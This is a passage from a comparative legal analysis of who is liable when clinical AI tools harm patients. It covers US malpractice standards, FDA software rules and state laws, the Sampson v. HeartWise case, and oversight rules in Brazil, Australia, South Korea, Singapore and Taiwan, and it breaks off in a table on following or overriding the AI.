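States differ in how much weight they give to what doctors usually do. Under the traditional approach, a doctor who follows the custom of her profession is not negligent, and expert witnesses tell the jury what that custom is. In other states, courts ask whether she acted reasonably and treat custom only as evidence.

The best-known case to depart from professional custom is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her ophthalmologists had not measured her eye pressure earlier because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. Washington's Supreme Court held them negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts have gone that far, but in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide judges, moved away from custom by defining the standard as competent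 care.

The difference matters for AI because there is little custom to follow yet. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA) use AI professionally, up from 38 per cent in 2023. But the average doctor had only 2.3 uses for it, and using AI to draft letters does not establish how radiologists should use it on head scans. As particular uses become routine, the standard of care may come to include them, as Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) expects. If it does, a radiologist who reads scans without AI would need to justify that choice.

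A patient suing for malpractice nearly always needs an expert from the doctor's field. Illinois requires a health professional's written report supporting the claim, normally when the patient files it, and Texas gives her 120 days after each defendant responds to provide one. Most claims settle before trial. If a case reaches trial, a jury usually chooses between the experts without giving reasons, and its verdict doesn't bind later juries. As a result, American courts are producing very little law on how carefully a clinician must check an AI.

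An American doctor is also more exposed to personal liability than an NHS doctor. Many hospital radiologists belong to independent practices, and a hospital is not ordinarily vicariously liable for contractors unless it led the patient to believe the contractors were its staff. The radiologist or her practice buys the malpractice insurance. If the insurer pays a claim on her behalf, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals consult before they let a doctor work there.

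### Software that escapes the FDA because a clinician can check it

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out the four conditions. All of them concern what the developer intends the software to do:

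1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to her, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

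The fourth condition relies on the clinician's judgment in place of FDA review. Suppose a program suggests a blood thinner and lists the guideline, the patient's kidney function and the drug interactions it considered. A doctor can follow that reasoning, so the FDA need not review the program. The developer doesn't have to show that doctors actually follow it. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. If a patient sues, their lawyer will read this information even if the doctor never did.

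The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The agency previously treated software that gave a single answer, instead of a list of options, as a device. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it now won't enforce the device rules against software that offers one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This spares developers from inventing poor alternatives to fill out a list, but a single recommendation is also easier to accept without thinking.

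The FDA has also dropped most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third condition, according to the National Law Review. It will instead consider urgency and the degree of automation when it assesses whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. That seems a better place to consider urgency, because a sepsis alert may display all its reasons and still leave a nurse no time to read them.

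The head CT tool analyses images, so it fails the first condition, counts as a device and needs the FDA's authorisation. In its rules for triage software, the FDA assumes that a radiologist will read every scan. Such software may notify her of an urgent case, but it may not remove scans from her queue or mark a location on the original image. A tool that highlights a suspected bleed also needs authorisation for detection or diagnosis. Neither type of authorisation obliges the radiologist to read the scan carefully.

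### The federal rule on discriminatory tools

One federal rule imposes a duty on users of medical AI. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, so it covers almost every hospital and most doctors. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. Hospitals and practices must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination.

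These duties took effect on 1 May 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the part of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, but left the duties concerning decision tools in place. The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces these duties and can ultimately seek to withdraw federal funding.

The AMA opposed the original proposal as a sweeping new liability. The final version is much more permissive, as the AMA acknowledges in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, but the organisation still objects that it puts new duties on physicians and exposes them to penalties. These duties are a burden for small practices, which can't easily find out which inputs a commercial algorithm uses. Federal rules also require developers of electronic health records to disclose certain information about the AI in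 their products, which would help, but in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the main requirement.

The regulation does little to help the patient with the brain bleed. A tool that examines only the pixels of a scan may use none of the listed characteristics as an input. The general ban on discrimination might apply if the tool missed more bleeds in older patients, but it would not cover a radiologist who simply overlooked a bleed.

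### California, Texas and Illinois

State legislators have been readier to require a human decision. The laws below cover quite different activities.

| Law | What it demands | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, since January 2025 | Only a physician or other competent licensed professional may deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary; an insurer's AI may not | Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance |
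| California AB 3030, since January 2025 | Providers must label clinical messages written by generative AI and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message | Medical boards for doctors; the state health department for facilities |
| Texas SB 1188, since September 2025 | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must stay within her licence, review the records the AI creates and tell patients she uses it | Attorney general, through civil penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation; licensing agencies |
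| Texas SB 815, since September 2025 | Companies that review treatment requests for insurers may not let an automated system make an adverse decision, even in part | Department of Insurance |
| Illinois HB 1806, since August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions; a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation |

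Only the Texas diagnosis law applies to the radiologist and her head CT tool. It requires her to review records that the AI creates, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. If the tool inserts "no haemorrhage" into a draft report, she must review that entry. The statute doesn't specify whether she must look at the scan again, how long she should spend on it or what she should know about the tool's failures. It places no duty on the hospital that sets her workload.

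California's message law lifts the labelling requirement for AI-written messages that a doctor has reviewed. This exemption is sensible if the doctor really reads the message, but it also gives a hurried doctor a reason to click "approve" without reading it. The patient then receives an AI-written message with no label.

Another California statute, AB 316, matters more in court. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute negligence and causation, or blame another party. A hospital can therefore argue that its radiologist was careful, but not that it isn't liable because the software acted by itself.

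### Why developers often escape

The learned intermediary doctrine usually applies when a patient sues a developer for failing to warn her. Under the doctrine, manufacturers of prescription drugs and devices must warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and decides what to use. An adequate warning to the doctor fulfills the manufacturer's duty. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an Alabama federal judge used the doctrine to dismiss claims against the distributor of a blood clot filter. The distributor had no duty to tell the patient directly that the filter was unsuitable for extended use.

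The doctrine suits developers of diagnostic AI. The manual for the head CT tool warns radiologists that the tool misses faint bleeds, and the patient has never heard of it. But the warning must be adequate, and that standard can be demanding. In 2022 the Alabama Supreme Court considered a bowel drug whose label advised doctors to test kidney function "periodically". The court held that an adequate warning can include instructions for reducing a risk as well as a description of it. Boranian (2022) criticised the decision for making manufacturers tell doctors how to practise medicine. The ruling could help patients in AI cases, because a developer whose manual warns that accuracy falls on older scanners might also have to tell radiologists what to do about it.

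The doctrine concerns warnings, so a patient can still allege that the tool itself was defective. But Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, points out that patients may struggle to learn how the product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design (which many states require), and to prove that the AI caused the outcome. The defendants may also blame each other. Some courts have doubted that software is a product, though that resistance is weakening.

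Federal authorisation does not always protect a device's developer from claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most rigorous form of approval blocks many such claims. Most AI devices reach the market by a less demanding route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Authorisation by this route generally doesn't block those claims.

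Contracts allocate much of the remaining liability. A developer can write into its licence that the doctor makes every clinical decision, which helps it argue that it had no duty to diagnose the patient. It can also require the hospital to indemnify it, perhaps even for a fault in the software. Such a clause is especially risky for a doctor in a small practice, because many malpractice policies exclude liability that the doctor took on by contract.

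### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

The Alabama Supreme Court considered a licence of this kind in May 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (case SC-2022-0847, full text on Justia). The software applied a University of Minnesota doctor's screening protocols and, as the court described it, did not involve machine learning. But its place between doctor and patient was much the same as that of a modern AI tool.

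Joshua Sampson was 29, and his family wanted to know whether they had inherited the congenital heart defect that killed his father in December 2014. His sister, a nurse, recommended a HeartWise clinic in Albertville. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic through their company, Isaac Health, and licensed the screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas business.

In August 2015 the clinic's staff gave Sampson its full battery of tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters. HeartWise employees typed them into the software, which marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". No independent doctor checked the report before HeartWise returned it. The clinic's ultrasound technician had measured Sampson's heart, and the software classed those measurements as normal. Saylor testified that he did not believe HeartWise had received the ultrasound images,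 and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. Saylor read the electrocardiogram and considered it normal, but the family's cardiology expert thought its quality so poor that he would have repeated it.

A nurse practitioner reviewed the report with Sampson in September. According to his mother, Sampson asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. Sampson collapsed at home on 5 October and died the same day. A private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition, which had led to a fatal heart rhythm disturbance.

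His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial court rejected the whole case without a trial. The Supreme Court ruled on its parts separately.

HeartWise won on the negligence claim. Under its licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray that a doctor orders and interprets. Alicia Sampson replied that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, citing an earlier case in which a court let a jury consider a distributor's liability after a vending machine electrocuted a child. The court accepted that mistakes in a report could injure patients, but held that HeartWise was responsible only for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols, while the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans,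 diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists. Sampson had not alleged a mistake in the data entry or the protocols, and her expert never testified that the report should have flagged a problem.

The fraud claim against HeartWise survived. Sampson's mother testified that the family had looked at the company's website before booking, and the court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Sampson had relied on it. The court did not decide whether HeartWise's statements were false, because HeartWise had not raised that point in the trial court. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because Sampson saw the sign and brochures there only after arriving for his appointment.

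The negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic also returned to the trial court, because the trial judge had wrongly granted the doctors judgment on those claims when they had never asked for it. The Supreme Court did not find that the doctors had been careless.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer avoided liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. This summary covers only part of the negligence ruling and omits the revived fraud claim. The missing evidence also mattered. A patient who could show that a bleed detector's threshold was wrong, or that it had never worked properly on the hospital's scanner, would be challenging something the developer was responsible for. Still, the court used the licence to help decide what HeartWise owed Joshua Sampson, who was not a party to it.

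### What doctors, hospitals and manufacturers want

The AMA published a framework for dividing responsibility on 29 October 2026. In *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, Bruce (2026) reports that it assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and health systems and criticises vendors' indemnity clauses. In *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, Vaidya (2026) summarises the argument that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and use is outside their control. The AMA wants accountability to follow whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. For the head CT tool, accountability would often fall on the developer for a high miss rate, the hospital for an unsuitable scanner and the radiologist for a scan she did not open.

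In November, Bettelheim reports, the AMA went further and called for federal and state legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to be required to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for the harmful errors that result when they require doctors to use a particular product.

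Much would depend on the words "as intended". The developer of the head CT tool intends a radiologist to read every scan, so a radiologist who signed a negative result without reading the scan would not have used the tool as intended and would get no protection. A radiologist who read the scan with reasonable care already has a defence. The protection would matter most to a doctor who followed the instructions but carelessly accepted a wrong answer, and whether she deserves it is disputed. It would also matter to careful doctors who want a claim dismissed before years of litigation.

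Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because many products are too opaque for hospitals to find flaws easily. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These positions conflict. If developers don't have to monitor their tools and hospitals can't, a drop in accuracy may go unnoticed until a clinician misses something.

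### When no clinician checks each decision

In most states, the health care provider is liable if something goes wrong while it is using an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, which develops standards for the technology. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), he also describes "a standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them.

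Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah shows how that assumption weakens. A patient on a blood pressure tablet might request a renewal when her potassium has risen dangerously since her last blood test. If a doctor signed the renewal in the pilot's first phase, an expert can testify that a competent doctor would have asked for a new test. In the last phase, probably no doctor has seen the request, so her claim would be against the company.

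Two defences that usually protect developers would then be weak. The learned intermediary doctrine assumes that a doctor receives the warning and makes the choice, but here there would be no such doctor. Doctronic also could not easily rely, as HeartWise did, on a term leaving the final decision to a physician. A patient who chose the service because of its advertising might also have a fraud claim of the kind that survived in Alabama.

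But the standard a court would apply is unsettled. The court could ask whether the AI behaved as a reasonable prescriber would, which would let the patient use familiar medical evidence. Or it could ask whether the company designed, tested and supervised its software with reasonable care, in which case the patient would need evidence from engineers and the company's internal records. A lawyer would also look at the conduct of the pharmacist who dispensed the tablets, since she is still a licensed professional.

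Doctronic has malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some of the responsibility. He said Utah was considering shared liability. The AMA's proposed shield protects physicians, so it would not affect her claim against the company.

### The head CT case in three states

The patient with the brain bleed has a different legal case in each of the three states, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

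| | California | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault she must prove for emergency hospital care | Ordinary negligence | Wilful and wanton negligence | Ordinary negligence |
| Prompt treatment would have helped 40 in 100 such patients | Claim ordinarily fails | Claim fails | A jury may consider the lost chance |
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering from doctors, 2026 | $470,000 | $250,000 | None |

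In California and Illinois, a radiologist who dismissed the AI's correct flag would have to persuade a jury that a competent colleague could have mistaken the spot for a calcification. The jurors would probably see the highlighted image, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that such a flag makes jurors less forgiving.

Her risk of liability is much lower in Texas if reading the scan counts as emergency care, because the patient must then prove something close to conscious indifference to an extreme risk. An honest misreading would not meet that standard, although signing the report without opening the scan might. Texas requires clinicians to review AI-created records, but an emergency patient harmed by a merely careless review would find it unusually hard to recover damages.

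If the AI also missed the bleed, the patient would want to sue the developer too, partly because a doctor's insurance policy often pays no more than $1 million per claim. Lifelong care for a brain injury can cost many millions of dollars, and none of the three states caps damages for that care. After *Sampson*, her lawyer would have to identify a specific fault in the tool and find an expert to support the claim. If she won, an indemnity clause could still require the hospital to pay.

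## Rules in Asia, Australia and the Americas, and how all the systems compare

Brazil regulates doctors who use medical AI more closely than California, Texas or Illinois do. Its medical council requires them to make every clinical decision themselves. Australia also regulates individual practitioners, but through its existing professional codes. South Korea requires human oversight under a general AI law that places its duties on businesses, while Singapore relies mostly on guidelines.

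### Brazil: the doctor decides

Brazil's medical regulator, the Conselho Federal de Medicina (Federal Council of Medicine), adopted its rules on AI in *Resolução CFM N° 2.454, de 11 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026). They took effect nationwide on 26 August, according to Batista's *Paciente pode recusar IA no atendimento médico?* (2026). The resolution binds doctors but is not a statute. Under Article 8, a doctor who breaches it faces professional sanctions, and the general law determines any civil or criminal liability.

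Article 4 allows doctors to use AI only as support and holds them ultimately responsible for decisions about diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. They must compare the AI's recommendations with the patient's condition and the scientific evidence, stay informed about the tool's known limits and biases, and note in the patient's record that they used it. A radiologist who signed the head CT tool's negative result without opening the scan would breach these duties even if the patient had no bleed.

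Under Article 18, prescribing is also always the doctor's decision. The last phase of Doctronic's Utah pilot, in which a physician sees only a sample of renewals, would therefore be hard to reconcile with the Brazilian rules. Doctors also may not let an AI tell a patient her diagnosis without human mediation.

Patients have a right to know when AI gives "relevant support" to their care (Article 5), although Article 11 seems to require doctors to disclose any use. Informed patients may refuse the AI. Refusal is simple to honour when a doctor opens a separate program, but many image-reading tools analyse every scan automatically, so a hospital using one would need a way to exclude an individual patient's images.

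The resolution offers doctors some protection in return. They may refuse tools without adequate scientific validation, and nobody may penalise them for rejecting an AI's advice if they act in line with technical and ethical standards. Article 3 also protects them from undue liability for failures attributable "exclusively" to the AI, if they can show they used it diligently, critically and ethically. This adds little protection. A radiologist who missed a bleed that a competent colleague would have seen is partly at fault, so the failure is not exclusively the AI's, and a careful radiologist already has a defence. The council also has no power to decide how civil courts award damages.

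Hospitals must also assess each system's risk before using it and set up internal governance, which the hospital's technical director supervises. A hospital that adopts its own AI systems needs a commission on AI and telemedicine under medical leadership. The rules apply to tools already in use, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts many older systems until their design changes significantly.

The risk categories rest on the questionable assumption that the responsible doctor will correct a tool's errors before they cause harm. For this reason, the council classes tools that support important clinical decisions without carrying them out as medium-risk. Tools that directly influence critical decisions are high-risk, and the head CT tool probably belongs in that category. But a tool that looks for slow-growing lung nodules might count as medium-risk and would then need regular rather than continuous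 monitoring. Brazil would monitor such a tool less closely because a doctor checks it, without first establishing how many errors doctors catch. Under the EU's draft guidelines, human review does not lower a tool's risk category.

The law firm Machado Meyer's *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications* calls the council's authority over the development, governance and oversight of AI systems "questionable". This objection applies more to the duties of hospitals and developers than to those of doctors, whose conduct the council plainly regulates. A hospital could challenge the governance rules in court without affecting the rule that the doctor decides.

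Compensation depends mainly on Brazil's consumer code of 1990. A private hospital is strictly liable for many defects in its services, but when the complaint concerns a doctor's error, courts generally require proof that the doctor was at fault. If the doctor is on its staff, the hospital then pays the compensation. At a public hospital, the patient sues the public body, which can recover the money from a doctor who was at fault. The code also makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It defines products to include intangible goods, so it covers software much more clearly than British law does.

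### Australia: existing codes, applied to AI

Australia has no separate AI statute for health care. According to HealthTimes, it relies instead on a combination of clinical safety guidance, device regulation and professional standards. Ahpra registers health practitioners together with the national boards for each profession. Its guidance, *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, last reviewed in August 2024, explains how the boards' codes of conduct apply to AI. It covers nurses, pharmacists and other registered professions as well as doctors.

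Under the guidance, practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and "must apply human judgment to any output of AI". This applies even if the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's device regulator, has approved the technology.

Ahpra is more specific than Britain's General Medical Council about what a clinician needs to know. It expects her, at a minimum, to review the product information, including how the developer trained the tool, which populations the developer tested it on, what it is for, and where clinicians should not use it. If the head CT tool's documentation excluded children, a radiologist who relied on the tool for a six-year-old could hardly claim to have met this standard.

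The guidance also recommends that "the user/organisation" test each tool before clinical use to confirm that it suits its purpose, but does not specify how they should divide the work. A large hospital can run the tool on a few thousand old scans and compare the results with the final diagnoses. A family doctor who buys a skin lesion app has neither the images nor the statistical training to do that, and would in practice have to rely on other people's tests.

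In Australia, tools that write up consultations usually fall outside device regulation, as many do in Britain, so practitioners have to check each note for accuracy. They also need the patient's informed consent before putting personal data into such a tool, and recording a consultation without consent may be a crime. For image-reading software, patients need less explanation, and practitioners don't have to describe how it works.

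The Medical Radiation Practice Board's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* requires registered professionals, such as radiographers and radiation therapists, to be able to "assert effective control over AI supported systems". A radiographer can decide whether to repeat a blurred scan before the AI analyses it, but she usually can't set the tool's alert threshold or choose when the vendor updates it. Her control therefore depends on what the hospital lets her do.

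Disciplinary bodies can use the boards' codes as evidence of proper conduct, but neither the codes nor the AI guidance gives a patient a claim for damages. Australian states have their own negligence statutes. In New South Wales, a professional is not negligent if she acted in a way her peers widely accepted as competent, unless the court considers their opinion irrational. This rule resembles the English test in *Bolam* and *Bolitho*.

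A public hospital usually pays for its employees' negligence. Private practitioners need their own insurance, and Ahpra advises them to ask their insurer if they are unsure whether their policy covers the AI tools they use. The Australian Consumer Law makes manufacturers strictly liable for goods with safety defects and expressly counts computer software as goods. It is less clear whether this includes software that the hospital uses online and that runs on the developer's servers.

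### South Korea: a statute for businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a decree that fills in its details, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields, including health care and medical devices.

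Article 34 requires businesses that supply high-impact AI, or products and services based on it, to manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and document what they have done. They must also make efforts to assess its effect on fundamental rights, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The decree requires them to publish on their website the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system. For the head CT tool, that person would probably be an employee of the developer, not the radiologist who reads the scan.

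South Korea's science ministry explains the oversight duty in *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a non-binding guideline that draws on the EU's AI Act. During development, a business must define when a person should intervene and provide a way to do so immediately, such as an emergency stop. Once the system is running, the business must plan regular checks for errors and falling performance, and train people to understand what the system can do.

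A company doesn't have to have someone watch the system around the clock, and it may give the task to existing staff. The science ministry's main concern is that the company clearly defines the authority to intervene and the criteria for doing so. The guideline uses medical diagnosis and prescribing as its examples of work in which the AI only assists the person who makes the decision.

A model form in the guideline shows how a company might record the risk that a diagnostic tool wrongly reports "no disease". One precaution it suggests is withholding the result when the uncertainty is too high. If the head CT tool did this, the radiologist would have no false reassurance to resist on those scans, but she would lose the tool's help where she might want it most.

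It is unclear whether a hospital has any of these duties. The Act regulates both developers and businesses that use a developer's AI to offer products or services. The law firm Shin & Kim points out that the Act excludes "users", meaning those who receive AI products or services. A hospital that buys the head CT tool receives a product, which suggests that it is a user. But it also uses the tool to sell patients a diagnostic service, so it could also be a regulated business. The Act has a separate category of "affected persons" for people whose lives, safety or rights the AI significantly affects. The patient fits that category well, which makes it easier to treat the hospital as the user. On that reading, the developer has to design for oversight, but the Act doesn't require the hospital to choose or train the person who carries it out.

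If the hospital does count as a business but doesn't substantially change the system, the decree lets it treat the developer's measures on risk management, explanation and user protection as its own. Human oversight is not on that list, so the hospital would have to arrange it itself.

Article 34 also treats a business as compliant if it has already taken equivalent measures under certain other laws listed in an annex to the decree. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* notes that the annex's provisions on digital medical devices took effect on 24 January, two days after the rest of the decree. A device manufacturer may therefore avoid doing the same work twice, as its European competitors want to do under the AI Act.

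The Act does not determine who compensates an injured patient. *Digital Healthcare 2025* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between the physician, the developer and the provider as unresolved. Under ordinary civil law, a patient who can prove that a doctor was negligent can sue the doctor and the hospital that employs her, and in practice the hospital is the obvious one to sue. South Korea's strict product liability statute covers manufactured or processed movable goods. This includes a scanner with built-in AI, but lawyers disagree about whether it includes software on its own.

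### Singapore and Taiwan: guidance for institutions

Singapore's main document on the subject is the health ministry's 2021 *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines* (AIHGle). The guidelines set out good practice for the developers of medical AI and the organisations that introduce it. Separate rules from the Health Sciences Authority cover software that counts as a medical device.

Clinicians must also follow their professions' ethical codes, most of which were written without AI in mind. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, compared five of these codes with four documents on AI and medical software. They describe documents that may each be comprehensive but fit together poorly. A hospital could follow the ministry's advice on introducing a tool while its doctors remained unsure what their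 code required when the tool's output conflicted with their judgment.

The same researchers question whether a clinician always needs to know how an AI reached its result. Doctors prescribed aspirin without fully understanding why it worked. For opaque tools, Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues suggest "justifiability" as an alternative. A professional can justify relying on a tool because it leads to good outcomes and suits the patient's values. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a hospital should use the head CT tool. It is less useful to a radiologist deciding whether a particular negative result is wrong, because she can't tell from a good average record where the software might have misread this scan. The researchers accept that explanations also serve error analysis and legal accountability.

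Singapore's courts apply a version of *Bolam* and *Bolitho* to diagnosis and treatment. A hospital is vicariously liable for its employees, while a self-employed specialist and her insurer usually pay for her mistakes. Singapore has no general strict liability for defective products, so a patient injured by a defective tool usually has to prove that the developer was negligent or rely on a contract, which she probably doesn't have.

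Taiwan has also chosen guidance for institutions. On 29 May 2026, its Ministry of Health and Welfare (衛生福利部) issued *醫療機構應用生成式人工智慧指引*, a guideline on generative AI in hospitals and clinics. It mentions over-reliance as one of the risks and is meant to help institutions with governance, internal audits and training. The guideline is expressly not mandatory, and each institution may adapt it to its circumstances.

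### How few countries have liability standards

The World Health Organization's European office, whose region extends to Central Asia, surveyed governments about AI in health care in 2024 and 2025. Of its 53 member states, 50 replied, according to AFP's *Stronger safeguards needed as AI healthcare grows in Europe* (2025). WHO/Europe reported that only 8 per cent (four countries) had liability standards for AI in health.

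Legal uncertainty was the top barrier to adopting AI for 43 countries, while 39 cited cost, according to UN News (2025). Nearly all said clear liability rules for manufacturers, deployers and users were important for encouraging adoption. David Novillo Ortiz, who advises WHO/Europe on AI, warned that without clear standards clinicians might hesitate to rely on AI tools and patients might have "no clear path for recourse".

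The 8 per cent figure covers only standards written for AI. Patients in the other 46 countries may still have a claim under ordinary fault rules, which apply to a misread scan whether or not software helped to read it. The survey is better evidence that governments consider these rules too uncertain than that the rules fail. It also came before EU countries began to apply the new Product Liability Directive. WHO/Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026) looks at EU countries more closely but uses the same survey, so it cannot confirm the result independently.

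### Seven systems compared

The table shows the usual legal position of a clinician who uses an AI tool to help diagnose a patient. "Who pays first" means the party that normally compensates a patient who has proved that a clinician was negligent, before the hospital, doctor and developer make any claims against each other.

| | Does a statute require oversight? | Who has the duty? | Must a clinician make the final decision? | Who pays first? | Is the manufacturer strictly liable? |
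|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, but the duties start in December 2027 for emergency triage and August 2028 for devices | Provider and deployer | Not under the AI Act; Italian law requires it | Usually the hospital or its insurer | Yes; the new directive expressly includes software |
| UK | No general duty; data protection law restricts automated decisions | Clinicians, through their regulators; NHS bodies, through safety standards | No statutory rule; doctors answer professionally for their decisions | NHS trust, through a state scheme in England; often the doctor's insurer in private care | Yes for goods; doubtful for software alone |
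| US | No general federal duty; some state laws cover particular uses | Depends on the state: practitioners, insurers or others | Only for some activities in some states | Insurer of the doctor or practice, or the hospital | Often, under state law; courts differ on software |
| South Korea | Yes, since January 2026 | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services using it | Not under the AI Basic Act | Usually the hospital | Yes for movable goods; disputed for software alone |
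| Singapore | No; guidelines | Developers and health care organisations; clinicians have their ordinary ethical duties | No specific rule in AIHGle | Hospital for employees; self-employed doctor or her insurer | No general strict liability |
| Australia | No; professional codes and guidance | Individual practitioner | She must apply her own judgment to every output | Public hospital, or the private practitioner's insurer | Yes, and goods include software |
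| Brazil | No; a binding medical council resolution requires it | Doctor, with governance duties for institutions | Yes | Usually the hospital or public body | Yes, and products include intangible goods |

The two general AI statutes, in the EU and South Korea, place duties on organisations and don't require a doctor to look at each output. In Brazil and Australia, where professional regulators wrote the rules, the duty falls mainly on the practitioner. The difference probably reflects each body's powers more than any judgment about who can best prevent errors. A medical council can suspend a radiologist but can't order a foreign software company to redesign its display. That power belongs to product regulators, which don't usually judge how a radiologist read a particular scan.

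### A duty on the hospital or a duty on the doctor

Suppose a hospital gives one radiologist 150 AI-assisted scans to report in a night, and she dismisses a correct flag after a two-second look. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, an EU regulator could ask whether the hospital gave her the necessary support. It could act before anyone was injured and require changes that would protect every patient on the night list. A regulator that supervises only doctors would start with how quickly she dismissed the flag. Her workload might explain her conduct, but disciplining her would not reduce the workload for the next radiologist.

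If the radiologist had only ten scans that night, good training and a consultant on call, the hospital would have met its duty under Article 26. Her two-second look would still not breach the AI Act, but Brazil's council could discipline her for failing to exercise critical judgment. The duty on the doctor therefore covers a lapse that the duty on the organisation does not, and European countries rely on their own professional regulators to deal with such lapses.

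Brazil has tried to impose both duties. Its resolution forbids institutions to set targets or policies that subordinate doctors' conduct, which might protect a radiologist whose manager penalised her for disagreeing with the AI too often. It is unclear whether the ban also covers a quota of 150 scans, because a quota limits her time without dictating her conclusion. The council also enforces the hospital's oversight duties largely through the technical director, who is a doctor, so responsibility for the organisation's failures can fall on another clinician.

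The rule that the doctor makes the final decision has less effect on who pays, because hospitals in all seven systems generally compensate patients for their employees' negligence with or without it. The rule matters more to a self-employed doctor, who may have to pay through her own insurance, and to a developer seeking a defence. In Alabama, HeartWise used a licence term to argue that clinical decisions belonged to the doctors. A Brazilian developer could make the same argument by citing the medical council's resolution, without having to negotiate a licence term.

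That argument would not necessarily succeed. Under Brazil's consumer code, the manufacturer of a defective product can avoid liability by proving that someone else was exclusively at fault. The council's resolution protects the doctor when the failure is exclusively the AI's. If a defective tool misses a visible bleed and a careless radiologist misses it too, neither the manufacturer nor the radiologist can show that the other side was exclusively at fault. The patient could then pursue the hospital for the radiologist's negligence and the manufacturer for the defect.

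If the bleed was too faint for a competent radiologist to see, strict product liability matters most. If an error in an update had made the tool miss bleeds it used to find, a patient in Brazil or Australia could claim against the manufacturer without proving that anyone had been careless. In South Korea, her claim might depend on whether the tool was built into the scanner, even though the country has an AI statute and Australia does not. In Singapore, she would have to prove that the developer had been negligent in preparing or testing the update.

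## When following or overriding the AI is negligent

In all seven systems, a claim against a supervising clinician usually depends on whether she was careless. Courts have said little about what counts as careless when an AI has offered its own answer. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on the duty of care or causation in such claims, so lawyers mostly reason from hypothetical cases.

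### The four combinations

The simplest hypotheticals vary two things: whether the AI was right and whether the clinician followed it.

| | Is harm likely? | Was there a breach? | Did the breach cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician follows | No | Rarely matters | No claim without harm |
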